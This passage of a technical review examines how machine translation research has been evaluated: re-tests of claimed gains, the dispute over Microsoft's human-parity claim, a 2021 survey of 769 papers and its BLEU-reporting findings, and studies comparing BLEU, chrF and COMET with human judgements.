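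Images did help when the text was incomplete. Wu and colleagues hid about 45% of the words, those that tend to describe visible things. The text-only system then scored 11.4 BLEU, and their two systems with images scored 14.8 and 16.7. With random numbers instead of images, the same two systems scored 11.4 and 12.1. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues had already found in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) that images help when part of the source is missing. They thought images otherwise added little because the data set's captions are short, repetitive and usually clear without a picture.

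A smaller text-only baseline and a run with random images would have revealed the problem in the earlier work. A metric other than BLEU would not have helped, because Wu and colleagues saw similar results with METEOR.

### A negative result that tuning overturned

Bad tuning can also make a good method look useless. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that their neural system needed more than 100 million words of translated text to outperform a phrase-based one, the main type of statistical system before neural networks. Many researchers accepted that neural translation was unsuitable for languages with little data unless they could add text from elsewhere.

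Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the neural system in this comparison had used settings meant for large amounts of training text. They repeated the comparison with German–English TED talks and adjusted the neural system step by step. With only 100,000 English words of training text, the average scores over three training runs were as follows.

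| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 |
| Neural, close to the 2017 settings | 0.0 |
| With standard improvements published since | 7.2 |
| With a smaller vocabulary of word pieces | 12.1 |
| With fewer words per training step | 12.4 |
| With much more dropout | 15.9 |
| With other settings tuned | 16.6 |

The neural system's final lead over the phrase-based system is only 0.7 points, but it is unlikely to be due to random variation between training runs. The standard deviations between runs were 0.19 for the phrase-based system and 0.26 for the neural one, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.19² + 0.26²) / 3), or about 0.19. With 3.2 million words, the tuned neural system led by 6.2 points, scoring 32.8 against 26.6 for the phrase-based system. The untuned neural system scored 25.7.

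Settings tuned on one data set may fail on another, so Sennrich and Zhang applied the same settings to about 90,000 Korean–English sentence pairs. The tuned neural system scored 10.4 BLEU, compared with 6.6 for the phrase-based system and 2.9 for the untuned neural system.

The experiment does not repeat the 2017 comparison exactly, because Koehn and Knowles gave their phrase-based system extra English text and Sennrich and Zhang did not. Even without that text, the phrase-based system still beat the untuned neural one, so the extra text cannot be the main reason for the reversal.

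The same experiment shows Denkowski and Neubig's result on a small scale. Adding a component that strengthens word-for-word translation raised the score of a partly tuned system trained on 100,000 words by 0.6 points, but lowered the score of the fully tuned system by 0.5.

Koehn and Knowles could have avoided the wrong conclusion by tuning the neural system separately for small amounts of data. Significance tests would not have helped, since a gap of nearly 16 BLEU points is significant under any test.

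### The human-parity dispute

These four re-tests relied mainly on automatic scores, so they show where BLEU gains came from but not whether readers would notice them. Human evaluation can show whether they would, but its design matters as much as the choice of baseline does in a BLEU comparison.

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), supported the claim with human evaluation as well as BLEU. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations against the Chinese source by direct assessment. The researchers ran significance tests, repeated the evaluation on several samples, and released the data.

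They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. In the main evaluation, their best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, so the machine had reached parity by this definition.

Under such a definition, low statistical power makes success easier. In each of the three additional samples, the human translation had a higher standardised score than the same system (0.21 against 0.18, 0.25 against 0.15, and 0.25 against 0.18). None of these gaps was significant on its own. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because they feared this would distort the standardisation of the scores.

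#### Whole documents instead of single sentences

The crowd workers had seen sentences one at a time, in random order. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the same human translation alongside the output of one of Microsoft's best systems and asked which they preferred (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*). The translators judged both single sentences and complete articles. The table shows how often they preferred the human translation, excluding ties.

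| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the source text better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Every result except the 46% was statistically significant. Even professionals could not tell which version was more faithful to the source when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. Some errors are visible only across sentences. In one article, the machine translation called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", while the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout.

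#### Text that was already a translation

Half of the Chinese test sentences were originally written in English. WMT had paid to have them translated into Chinese so that it could use the same texts in both directions, and Microsoft's system then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, therefore analysed text first written in Chinese separately from text first written in English. Five people ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view. For the Chinese originals, the human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's. For the English originals, Microsoft's was slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's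 own crowd ratings for the Chinese originals alone, and the human translation was again significantly better. This is especially good evidence because the raters and the procedure were the same as in the original study.

The results also depended on the raters' training. For texts originally written in Chinese, two professional translators saw a clear gap between the human and Microsoft translations. Three bilingual language-processing researchers saw a smaller gap that was not significant, and they agreed with one another less than the professionals did.

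*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) found that translated source text also affected other test sets, inflating human scores for machine translation across 17 WMT translation directions and sometimes changing the ranking of systems.

#### The number of different sentences

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, also found that Microsoft's main evaluation covered only 181 different sentences. It had more than 1,800 ratings per system, but some were for quality control and the rest were nine ratings of each sentence. On the 92 sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation averaged 67.1 and Microsoft's best system 64.3. On the other 89, the system led by 73.8 to 70.0. Repeated ratings make the score for each sentence more reliable, but they don't show how the systems would do on other sentences.

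Graham and colleagues also criticized both re-tests for using few raters, whose agreement was low, and an older ranking method. Neither team had calculated how large a difference its re-test could detect. Toral and colleagues acknowledged that five evaluators and one language direction were a narrow basis for general conclusions.

Even so, the two re-tests had similar results, and the claim of parity does not hold when professionals judge translations of original Chinese news in context. Microsoft's improvement over earlier machine translation did hold up, since Toral and colleagues' raters ranked its system far above Google's. The original study needed whole documents, text first written in Chinese, professional raters, and enough different sentences to detect a modest gap.

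### Ney's defence of the field

Hermann Ney, one of the researchers who had re-tested context-aware translation, spoke on a WMT panel in 2021. According to Libovický's (2021) summary in *Machine Translation Weekly 94*, he argued that the history of machine translation would have been the same with any metric that correlated even slightly with human opinion.

Libovický, who also works on machine translation, thought this was probably partly true, because the major breakthroughs were large enough to be obvious in any metric. But Libovický added that if only those advances count, most research is irrelevant and most papers, including Libovický's own, have little value. The comment ends with "Maybe it is true afterall".

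The re-tests support part of Ney's argument. Denkowski and Neubig's changes to their baselines added about four to six BLEU points, and another reasonable metric would very likely have shown an improvement too. The gains that later failed or needed a new explanation were mostly below 1.5 points. The metric was not the main problem in these cases either. Kim and colleagues' context system, for example, improved on TER as well as BLEU before they raised the dropout rate.

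Even a large BLEU gap can favour the system that people rate lower. Google's online system scored 33.6 BLEU against WMT's original reference and Microsoft's best system scored 28.1, but the crowd workers rated them 54.1 and 69.0 out of 100. Microsoft's system scored higher, 20.7 to 17.7, against a new reference that Microsoft had commissioned. Hassan and colleagues had noticed that people paid to produce references often use online machine translation, and a reference made that way would favour the system it came from.

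Ney's argument also concerns the field's long-term direction, which depends on many results and on what people go on to use. It does not support a half-point gain reported in a single paper. Dropout alone changed Kim and colleagues' baseline scores by more than two BLEU points.

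## 2021: A survey of 769 papers from 2010 to 2020

Marie and colleagues read 769 machine-translation papers and recorded which checks each one reported. This let them measure how common weak evaluation is, which re-tests of individual methods can't show. They found that more and more papers relied on BLEU differences alone, although earlier work had already explained every fault Marie and colleagues counted. The survey won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

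### How the survey worked

The papers came from ACL's main conference, its counterparts for North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region (NAACL, EACL and AACL), and two other conferences, EMNLP and CoNLL. The researchers searched ACL's online archive for titles containing "MT" or "translation" and kept the papers that compared the translation quality of at least two systems. The number of papers per year ranged from 40 in 2011 to 115 in 2019, and 218 were from 2019 or 2020.

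For each paper, they noted:

- which automatic metrics the authors used
- whether people evaluated the translations
- whether the authors tested the differences between metric scores for statistical significance
- whether they compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers
- whether they used SacreBLEU
- if they copied scores, whether all the systems had used exactly the same prepared data for training, tuning and testing

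The survey marked a paper "yes" if at least one comparison qualified. A paper with ten comparisons and a significance test for only one counts as having tested, so the survey probably makes testing look more common than it was. The same goes for SacreBLEU, since a "yes" doesn't mean that the authors reported the signature or scored every system with the program. The rule is strict for copied scores, because one copied number among many newly computed ones is enough for a "yes".

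The rule for human evaluation was stricter. A paper counted as a "no" if people had checked only one kind of error, such as pronouns. The critics of 2006 had recommended this kind of focused evaluation for problems that hardly affect BLEU, so some of the papers counted as having no human evaluation may have followed their advice.

### What the papers reported

| Practice | Period | Share of papers |
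|---|---|---|
| Reported BLEU | 2010–2020 | 98.8% |
| Reported BLEU with no other metric and no human evaluation | 2010–2020 | 74.3% |
| The same | 2019–2020 | 82.1% |
| Tested significance | 2011, the highest year | 65.0% |
| Compared results with copied scores | 2019–2020 | nearly 40% |
| Compared systems that had used different data | 2019–2020 | 38.5% |
| Combined all these faults and did not use SacreBLEU | 2019–2020 | 17.4% |

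All but nine of the 769 papers used BLEU, but researchers reported other metrics less often in 2019 and 2020 than before. The two figures for papers that used only BLEU imply a rate of about 71% for 2010 to 2018, when more authors added a second metric such as TER or METEOR.

Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics from the same decade, leaving out variants and metrics meant only for single sentences. Their inventors had shown that they agreed better with human judgement than BLEU did. Yet 89% of them appeared in no translation paper at these conferences other than the one that proposed them. Only chrF and RIBES, which focuses on word order, appeared in more than two papers. Reviewers may be partly responsible. One reviewer for ACL 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it gave METEOR scores and no BLEU.

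Significance testing peaked at 65%, or 26 of 40 papers. The rate fell sharply from 2016, and in most papers authors came to judge a difference in BLEU by its size alone. They called differences "small", "large" or "significant" as if everyone agreed on what these words meant.

Before 2015, papers rarely copied BLEU scores from other papers. In 2019 and 2020, nearly two in five papers compared their own results with copied scores, and some of these papers still did not use SacreBLEU.

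The 38.5% for different data means 84 papers, nearly all of those that copied scores. The researchers checked the data only in papers that copied, but the percentage must be a share of all 218 papers from those two years. As a share of the papers that copied, it would be about 33 papers, fewer than the 38 that combined every fault, including different data. The 84 papers compared a new method with an old one while also changing the training text or its preparation, so readers could not tell from the scores which change had helped. The survey left out doubtful cases and papers whose purpose was to study the data itself.

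In the 38 papers with every fault, the evidence for a better method was a gap between the paper's own BLEU score and a copied one. These papers used no standard scoring program, significance test or matching data. Marie and colleagues say the conclusions may be valid, but the evaluations cannot support them.

#### How many papers used human evaluation

Later researchers cite two different rates of human evaluation from the survey. Kocmi told an audience in 2022 that less than 10% of the papers conducted it. Zouhar and Kocmi write in the introduction of one paper that more than 90% had no human evaluation, and in an appendix of the same paper that "at most 15%" had it.

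The survey plots the rate of human evaluation by year but gives no overall figure in its text. Both citations could be right if the rate peaked at roughly 15% and averaged below 10%, but neither source explains its number. The survey does report that 74.3% of the papers used only BLEU, so at most 25.7% can have included human evaluation, and at most 17.9% in 2019 and 2020. The real rates must have been lower, because some of the remaining papers only added another automatic metric.

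### Gaps in the counts

The survey excluded WMT, although it is devoted to machine translation. WMT papers can sometimes use human ratings that the organisers collect, so including them would probably have raised the rate of human evaluation. The survey also excluded machine-learning conferences, where some of the most influential translation research appeared. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer is missing both because it appeared at such a conference and because its title does not mention translation. Marie and colleagues planned to add these conferences later. Until someone does, the percentages describe only one group of conferences, and it is hard to guess whether evaluation in machine-learning papers was better or worse.

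The survey counted a significance test as absent if the paper didn't mention one. Some authors may have run a test without reporting it, but their readers still wouldn't have had the result.

Libovický (2021), in *Machine Translation Weekly 85*, objected that the survey considered only the papers themselves. Many teams also publish their code, and the training scripts often contain details that the paper omits. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can repeat these experiments exactly. It is a weaker defense of copying scores, because published code helps only if someone uses it to rerun the earlier system, and researchers who copy a score haven't rerun it.

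The survey also did not record whether researchers had trained their systems several times. A team that reported the spread over five training runs instead of a bootstrap result would be counted as having done no significance test.

Marie and colleagues noticed that recent papers tended to use stronger baselines than papers from the start of the decade, when most baselines were basic systems without refinements. They also noticed that authors claimed general improvements based on the same few language pairs, nearly always with English as the source or target language. They did not count how often either occurred.

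### Experiments with WMT 2020 systems

Counting faults doesn't show whether they lead to wrong conclusions, so the researchers tested this using translations that teams had submitted to WMT in 2020 and some systems they trained themselves on the WMT data.

#### Relying on one metric

In the Japanese–English example from the beginning, NiuTrans led Tohoku-AIP-NTT by a statistically significant 1.1 BLEU, but the human judges put Tohoku first. On chrF, Tohoku led by 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was not significant.

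The Chinese–English rankings differed more. WeChat AI had the highest BLEU score, 36.9, which was 0.3 points ahead of Volctrans. On chrF, Volctrans came first, significantly ahead of the next four systems, and WeChat AI was not in the top five. The human judges also ranked Volctrans first. WeChat AI's BLEU lead over Volctrans was not significant, so a significance test would have prevented a false claim. For Japanese–English, the same test would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

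Both examples favour chrF, which is a little misleading. On the 3,344 pairs of systems in the Microsoft collection, Kocmi and colleagues found that chrF agreed with human judges 75.6% of the time and BLEU 74.6%. At WMT 2020, according to Kocmi's slides, BLEU correlated better with human ratings (0.837, against 0.743 for chrF). Without the Chinese–English systems, one of which caused problems, chrF was slightly ahead, at 0.864 to 0.832. Researchers can use a second string-based metric to check whether a BLEU gain depends on the metric, but not to determine reliably which system is better.

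#### Processing the text before scoring

Marie and colleagues applied common processing steps to finished translations and their references, then scored them again with SacreBLEU to show what can go wrong with copied scores.

| Processing | Tohoku, Japanese–English BLEU | Volctrans, Chinese–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| Lowercasing | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation normalization | 25.5 | 37.8 |
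| Tokenization | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenization and punctuation normalization | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same, with more aggressive tokenization | 27.8 | 39.5 |

A team could copy Tohoku's score of 25.5, build a system that produces exactly the same translations, and still report a gain of 2.3 BLEU by processing the text as in the last row. That gain is twice NiuTrans's lead. With Volctrans's score and translations, the gain would be 2.9 BLEU.

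chrF was less sensitive to tokenization. The processing in the last row raised Tohoku's chrF score by only 0.5 points, from 53.6 to 54.1. Lowercasing added 1.3 points, almost as much as it added to BLEU.

#### Preparing the training data

The researchers also trained English–German and Japanese–English systems with identical settings and varied only how they prepared the data. In most versions they used truecasing, which gives each word its usual capitalisation, so that "The" at the start of a sentence becomes "the". They also removed training sentences above a maximum length in word pieces. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from those in the first row.

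| Preparation | English–German BLEU | Japanese–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Truecasing, maximum length 120 | 30.9 | 20.4 |
| No truecasing, maximum length 120 | 31.5* | 21.1* |
| Truecasing, maximum length 100 | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| Truecasing, maximum length 80 | 29.8* | 20.0 |
| Truecasing, maximum length 60 | 26.6* | 18.5* |
| As in the first row, after filtering out text in the wrong language | 30.3* | 20.7 |
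| As in the first row, without one of the text collections | 30.7 | 19.6* |

Papers rarely mention removing long sentences from the training data because it is so routine, yet lowering the maximum sentence length from 120 to 60 reduced the English–German score by 4.3 BLEU. If one team used the lower limit and a second team copied its score but trained with the higher limit, the second team could credit its new method with a gain that came from longer training sentences.

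Between the second and third rows, the system without truecasing scores 0.7 points higher on English–German, but the two systems also differ in maximum length, so these rows alone cannot show whether truecasing is harmful. The first two rows can, at least in principle, because they differ only in truecasing.

The smaller differences may partly reflect chance in training, since the settings list a single random seed. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the loss of 4.3 points.

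#### One broken sentence

In one experiment, Marie and colleagues changed only the last sentence of Tohoku's output. Replacing it with an empty line left the BLEU score at 25.5, while replacing it with one token repeated 10,000 times lowered the score to 18.7. The repeated token also lowered Volctrans's score from 36.6 to 32.2. A paired bootstrap test showed no significant difference in either case.

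BLEU fell because it pools its counts across sentences. The 10,000 repeated tokens match almost nothing in the reference, but they still count in the totals by which BLEU divides the matches, so all four precisions shrink by about the same factor. Ignoring the brevity penalty, a fall from 25.5 to 18.7 means that the repeated token made up about 27% of the damaged output and that the other sentences contained about 27,000 words. The Chinese–English score fell less because that output was longer.

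The bootstrap result follows from the way the test draws sentences. In a test set of n sentences, the chance that a resample leaves out one particular sentence is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37

for any n in the hundreds or more. When a resample omits the broken sentence, the original and damaged outputs are identical and tie. The original wins in the other 63% of resamples, often by a wide margin, but the test counts only wins. Since 63% is far below the required 95%, the difference is not significant.

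The chance that a resample misses every broken sentence is about 14% if there are two, 5% if there are three and 2% if there are four, so three or four failures in a thousand sentences would be enough for significance. Under approximate randomization, the original experiment would be even further from significance, with a p-value of 1. Swapping identical translations changes nothing, and swapping the broken one only moves the fault to the other system's output, so every shuffle produces the same absolute gap of 6.8 BLEU.

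The test result is sensible because one failure is poor evidence of how often the system would fail on other sentences, and a different test set might not trigger it. A developer would still want to know about the failure, and could find it by looking at the output or at the length ratio that SacreBLEU prints. Papers rarely report this ratio.

The experiment shows that a large gap need not be significant, but it is an extreme case because the whole gap comes from a single sentence. Marie and colleagues concluded more broadly that the significance of a difference is independent of its size. Between real systems, however, the differences are spread over many sentences, and larger gaps usually have lower p-values, as Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found in 2012.

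### A guideline and a score

The survey ends with four rules for papers that rely on automatic scores:

1. Do not rely on BLEU alone. Add or substitute a metric that agrees better with human judgement, or a human evaluation.
2. Test differences between scores for statistical significance, whatever their size.
3. Do not compare copied scores. If this is unavoidable, compute the new scores in exactly the same way, with a tool that guarantees comparability, and give all the information needed to reproduce them.
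4. To show that a method is better, compare systems that used exactly the same prepared data, unless the method itself depends on particular data.

Marie and colleagues turned the rules into a score from 0 to 4, giving a paper one point for each rule it follows. If the fourth rule doesn't apply, the paper gets that point anyway. They intended the score to help authors check their own work and conference organisers identify trustworthy papers.

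The invented paper with 27.4 and 26.9 BLEU would get 2 points if its authors had trained both systems on the same data and scored them with SacreBLEU. Running a bootstrap and adding chrF would raise its score to 4. Both steps take only a few minutes, so they are worth doing, but a paper can get full marks without anyone reading a translation because the first rule gives a chrF score the same credit as weeks of work by professional translators.

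The score would also not reflect the mistakes found in most of the re-tests. Researchers who added a second encoder for context could have followed all four rules and still credited the context with a gain that random words produced equally well. Marie and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that follows the guideline is better but can still have flaws.

Also in 2021, Kocmi and colleagues asked researchers to publish their systems' translations of public test sets. The four rules don't require this, but doing so would remove much of the need to copy scores.

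The average score of the 769 papers fell over the decade. Libovický noted a small recovery in the final year, when the debate about automatic metrics had become more prominent again.

### Why testing declined

Other areas of natural language processing also neglected significance tests. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, examined the long papers from the ACL 2017 conference and that year's papers in the journal TACL. The papers covered dozens of tasks, and only 26 of the conference papers used BLEU.

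| | ACL 2017 | TACL 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with experiments | 180 | 33 |
| Tested significance | 63 (35%) | 18 (55%) |
| Tested but did not name the test | 21 | 3 |
| Named an unsuitable test | 6 | 0 |

By this count, only 36 of the 180 conference papers, or a fifth, named a test that suited their data. Unsuitable choices included the t-test for metrics that are not averages and the bootstrap for very small test sets. The translation survey counted any kind of significance test, so some of the papers it counted may have made similar mistakes.

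Corrections for multiple comparisons were rarer still, appearing in 3 of the 110 conference papers that used several data sets. Dror and colleagues also found that many authors used "significant" to mean "large" or "important", a habit also found in the translation papers.

Significance testing had clearly declined in machine translation, though a single year of papers can't show whether it had declined across language processing. The decline in machine translation began just as neural systems were replacing statistical ones. Libovický suspected that researchers had copied the style of the first neural papers. The first neural systems, in 2014 and 2015, were interesting because they worked at all. Their inventors wanted to show that the results were comparable to statistical systems and worth further research, so they didn't need to prove a small advantage.

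The next important papers had the opposite reason to skip careful tests. In 2015, Rico Sennrich and colleagues began splitting rare words into pieces and introduced back-translation, which creates extra training data by machine-translating text from the target language. These methods, like the Transformer in 2017, brought gains so large that nobody doubted them. Libovický thought these papers might have unintentionally become the model of a good neural translation paper, so that later authors left out the tests even when their own gains were small.

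This explanation fits the timing, but nobody has tested it, and Libovický offers it as only part of the reason. The spread of copied scores, which rule out a paired test, must also have contributed. Copying cannot be the whole explanation either, because most papers in 2019 and 2020 did not copy scores and could have run a test on their own systems.

Changes in software may also have made testing less convenient. Moses, the standard toolkit for statistical translation, included a paired bootstrap test. Researchers who moved to neural toolkits and scored their output with SacreBLEU had to find a test elsewhere, because SacreBLEU did not offer one until version 2.0. Marie and colleagues used version 1.5 in their experiments.

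## 2018 to 2024: How well a BLEU gain predicts what human judges prefer

Most papers in the 2021 survey offered a BLEU gain as their only evidence that a new system translated better. Between 2018 and 2024, several studies tested that evidence by comparing BLEU scores with human ratings of the same translations. Raters usually preferred the system with the higher score. But for gains of one or two points, which are typical of published papers, they often preferred the lower-scoring system or saw no clear difference.

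### A review of 284 correlations

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) applied a standard from medical research to BLEU: a substitute measure is useful only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the outcome that matters. Medical researchers, for example, sometimes judge a drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see whether the patients live longer.

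Reiter searched ACL's online archive for papers that compared BLEU with human evaluation and kept those that reported a correlation across at least five systems or texts. This produced 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter classed correlations of 0.85 or more as high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and those from 0 to 0.70 as low. These categories were adapted from German criteria for substitute measures in medicine.

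Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but they were poor for individual translations and for programs that generate text without translating it. Even the results for whole systems varied widely between similar studies. The table gives BLEU's correlation with human rankings of news translation at WMT.

| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
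| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

All 12 correlations from before 2013 are below 0.70, while six of the eight later ones are medium or high. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) suggest in *Tangled up in BLEU* that the early values were low because BLEU underrated strong rule-based systems, a problem the critics of 2006 had found. By 2016, few such systems took part in WMT. WMT also switched to a different type of correlation in 2014, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable.

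Reiter concluded that BLEU was good enough for its original purpose of helping developers weed out bad ideas, but should not be a paper's main evidence that a method works. Its correlation with human judgments ranged from −0.43 to 0.90 for the same two languages and the same kind of text, which makes it hard to predict whether BLEU will agree with human judges in a new experiment. The human evaluations also had a weakness, because none of them measured the effect on real users. Reiter suggested that companies with online translation services publish how BLEU compares with the results of their own trials, which give different users different systems.

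The review searched for studies by words in their titles, so it missed some relevant ones. Colleagues pointed out several, and Reiter found that these studies were consistent with the review's main conclusions.

### How a few bad systems inflate a correlation

One very bad system can make the correlation between BLEU and human ratings misleadingly high. Suppose four systems have BLEU scores of 30 or 31 and human ratings of 70 or 71, with one system for each combination. BLEU then has no relation to the ratings, and the correlation is 0. If a fifth system scores 10 BLEU and people rate it 40, the correlation jumps to 0.998. BLEU scores now separate the terrible system from the rest, but they still cannot rank the four good ones, which is the ranking a researcher with a decent baseline needs.

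Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in the WMT 2019 results. They identified unusually good or bad systems from their human scores:

z = (score − median score) / (1.483 × median distance from the median score)

They removed every system with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. Using medians instead of averages kept extreme systems from distorting this outlier test.

| Direction | Systems | Correlation of BLEU with human ratings | Systems left | Correlation without the extreme systems |
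|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 9 | 0.58 |
| English–German | 22 | 0.97 | 20 | 0.81 |
| German–Czech | 11 | 0.87 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Chinese–English | 15 | 0.90 | 13 | 0.81 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.97 |

With all systems included, BLEU looked almost as good for English–German as YiSi-1 and ESIM, two metrics that use neural language models and had correlations of 0.99. Without the two extreme systems, their correlations fell to 0.92 and 0.93, and BLEU's fell to 0.81. For Gujarati–English, removing extreme systems raised BLEU's correlation because BLEU had scored a poor system too highly. Publishing only the correlation without extreme systems would hide that error.

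The organisers of the WMT 2019 metrics task had also noticed that correlations with human judgments sometimes fell to zero or below among the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues showed that this is little evidence that metrics fail on good translations, because the correlation among a handful of systems close in quality is mostly noise, whether the systems are good or bad. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was −1 for the four systems that people ranked highest but 1 for those ranked second to fifth, so replacing one system reversed the result.

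### Wrong decisions by size of gain

Mathur and colleagues then tested whether relying on BLEU would lead to the same decision as the human judges' for 1,362 pairs of WMT 2019 systems. For each pair, they ran a bootstrap test on the BLEU difference and a significance test on the direct assessment scores.

| BLEU difference | Result of the human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Not significant | In about half of the pairs, people rated one system significantly higher. |
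| Significant, up to 3 points | In more than half of the pairs, people's ratings did not differ significantly. |
| Significant, 3 to 5 points | In about a quarter of the pairs, the two systems were of similar quality. |

A reader who trusts every significant BLEU gain and dismisses all others would accept many improvements that the human evaluation could not confirm and miss many real differences. Requiring a larger gain reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Mathur and colleagues concluded that a conference would have to demand an enormous BLEU gain to accept only meaningful improvements. A threshold low enough to avoid rejecting good ideas would be too low to serve any purpose.

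The other four metrics also made errors, though chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM made fewer than BLEU. More than half of the wrong decisions made by any one of the five metrics were also made by the other four. TER made about as many errors as BLEU, and 80% of them overlapped with BLEU's, so reporting TER alongside BLEU provides little protection against a wrong conclusion.

Some of the false acceptances may be real improvements that were too small for the human evaluation to detect, even with the 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system that WMT typically collected. The two systems in each pair also came from different teams, unlike those in most papers. The pattern held when Mathur and colleagues kept only neural systems from researchers, but these systems were still unrelated to each other.

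### Microsoft's 3,344 pairs

In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues compared metrics with human judgements on 3,344 pairs of systems, covering 101 languages, from the Microsoft collection, which is closer to ordinary research than WMT's data. They rejected correlation as a measure because some metrics have different ranges for different languages, so a two-point gain in one language may not correspond to a two-point gain in another. They calculated pairwise accuracy instead:

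accuracy = pairs in which the metric and the human judges prefer the same system / all pairs

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table also gives the accuracy on pairs whose human ratings differ significantly, at two levels of strictness.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with p < 0.05 | 1,176 pairs with p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 96.2% |
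| TER | 75.6% | 89.2% | 96.2% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

Among the 1,717 pairs of systems in which human judges clearly preferred one, BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203 and COMET did so in about 60. The median BLEU difference in those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, a gain that many researchers would have trusted without a significance test.

Calculated from these figures, accuracy on the other 1,627 pairs works out to about 60% for BLEU and 70% for COMET. A disagreement with the human ratings on these pairs is weaker evidence against a metric, because different annotators or sentences could easily have reversed those ratings.

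BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on the language and the kind of text. On the clearly separated system pairs, BLEU and COMET were both right every time for English–Polish (57 pairs), but for English–French (62 pairs) BLEU was right 64.5% of the time and COMET 98.4%. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions (78 pairs), BLEU was right 61.5% of the time and COMET 93.6%. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that string-based metrics work poorly on the broken sentences of natural speech when the reference is fluent. These subsets are small, and their pairs are not independent, because a campaign with four systems produces six pairs.

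COMET might have had an unfair advantage because its developers trained it on human ratings of WMT news translations. To check this, Kocmi and colleagues looked at news translations into languages that WMT's human evaluations had never covered. COMET still led by 97.3% to 89.9%. They recommended COMET as the main metric and chrF as a second, partly because trained metrics can have unexpected faults, such as COMET's low sensitivity to wrong numbers and names.

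### Whether a significance test improves the decision

Kocmi and colleagues also compared trusting every difference in a metric, however small, with ignoring pairs of systems whose scores did not differ significantly in a paired bootstrap test.

| Metric | Accuracy when believing every difference | Accuracy on significant differences only | Ignored pairs that people clearly separated |
|---|---|---|---|
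| BLEU | 74.6% | 83.4% | 378 (27.4% of ignored pairs) |
| COMET | 83.4% | 95.1% | 204 (17.3% of ignored pairs) |

The bootstrap test made the remaining BLEU comparisons more reliable but left fewer of them. The 378 pairs are 27.4% of about 1,380, so the test removed roughly two pairs in five. On the removed pairs, BLEU would have agreed with the human ranking about 62% of the time. About one in six of the significant BLEU differences still favored the system with the lower human score.

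COMET without a significance test was as accurate as BLEU with one, and it covered all 3,344 pairs. With a test, COMET was wrong about one time in 20.

Kocmi and colleagues treated the human ratings as correct, although their method did not let annotators mark critical errors separately from minor ones.

### Whether BLEU made Microsoft reject better systems

If BLEU is wrong this often, it may also have led developers to abandon good ideas. The 2021 paper's abstract claims that relying on BLEU alone held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions at Microsoft. The claim rests on data from 333 campaigns in which annotators rated three systems side by side: Microsoft's best system from the previous year, its newest version, and a system from another provider.

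Microsoft's developers had mainly used BLEU to choose which new versions to send for human evaluation, and they usually dropped a version that lowered the score. BLEU had no such influence on the other providers' systems. Kocmi and colleagues compared the metrics' accuracy in these two cases, counting only pairs of systems in which human judges clearly preferred one.

| | Two Microsoft systems (161 pairs) | Microsoft against another provider (246 pairs) |
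|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| COMET | 98.1% | 98.4% |

BLEU's lead on the Microsoft pairs, 160 to 158, is too small to mean much. Surprisingly, though, its usual disadvantage disappeared where it had helped to choose the systems. The proposed explanation is that versions people would have preferred never reached the annotators if they scored lower on BLEU, so few of BLEU's errors could show up in the comparison.

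However, the selection may have left only pairs that any metric could judge. Eleven of the 12 metrics, including TER and chrF, were right on more than 95% of the Microsoft pairs. Kocmi and colleagues mentioned this possibility and called their evidence indirect. They had not shown the rejected systems' translations to human judges, which would be necessary to settle the question.

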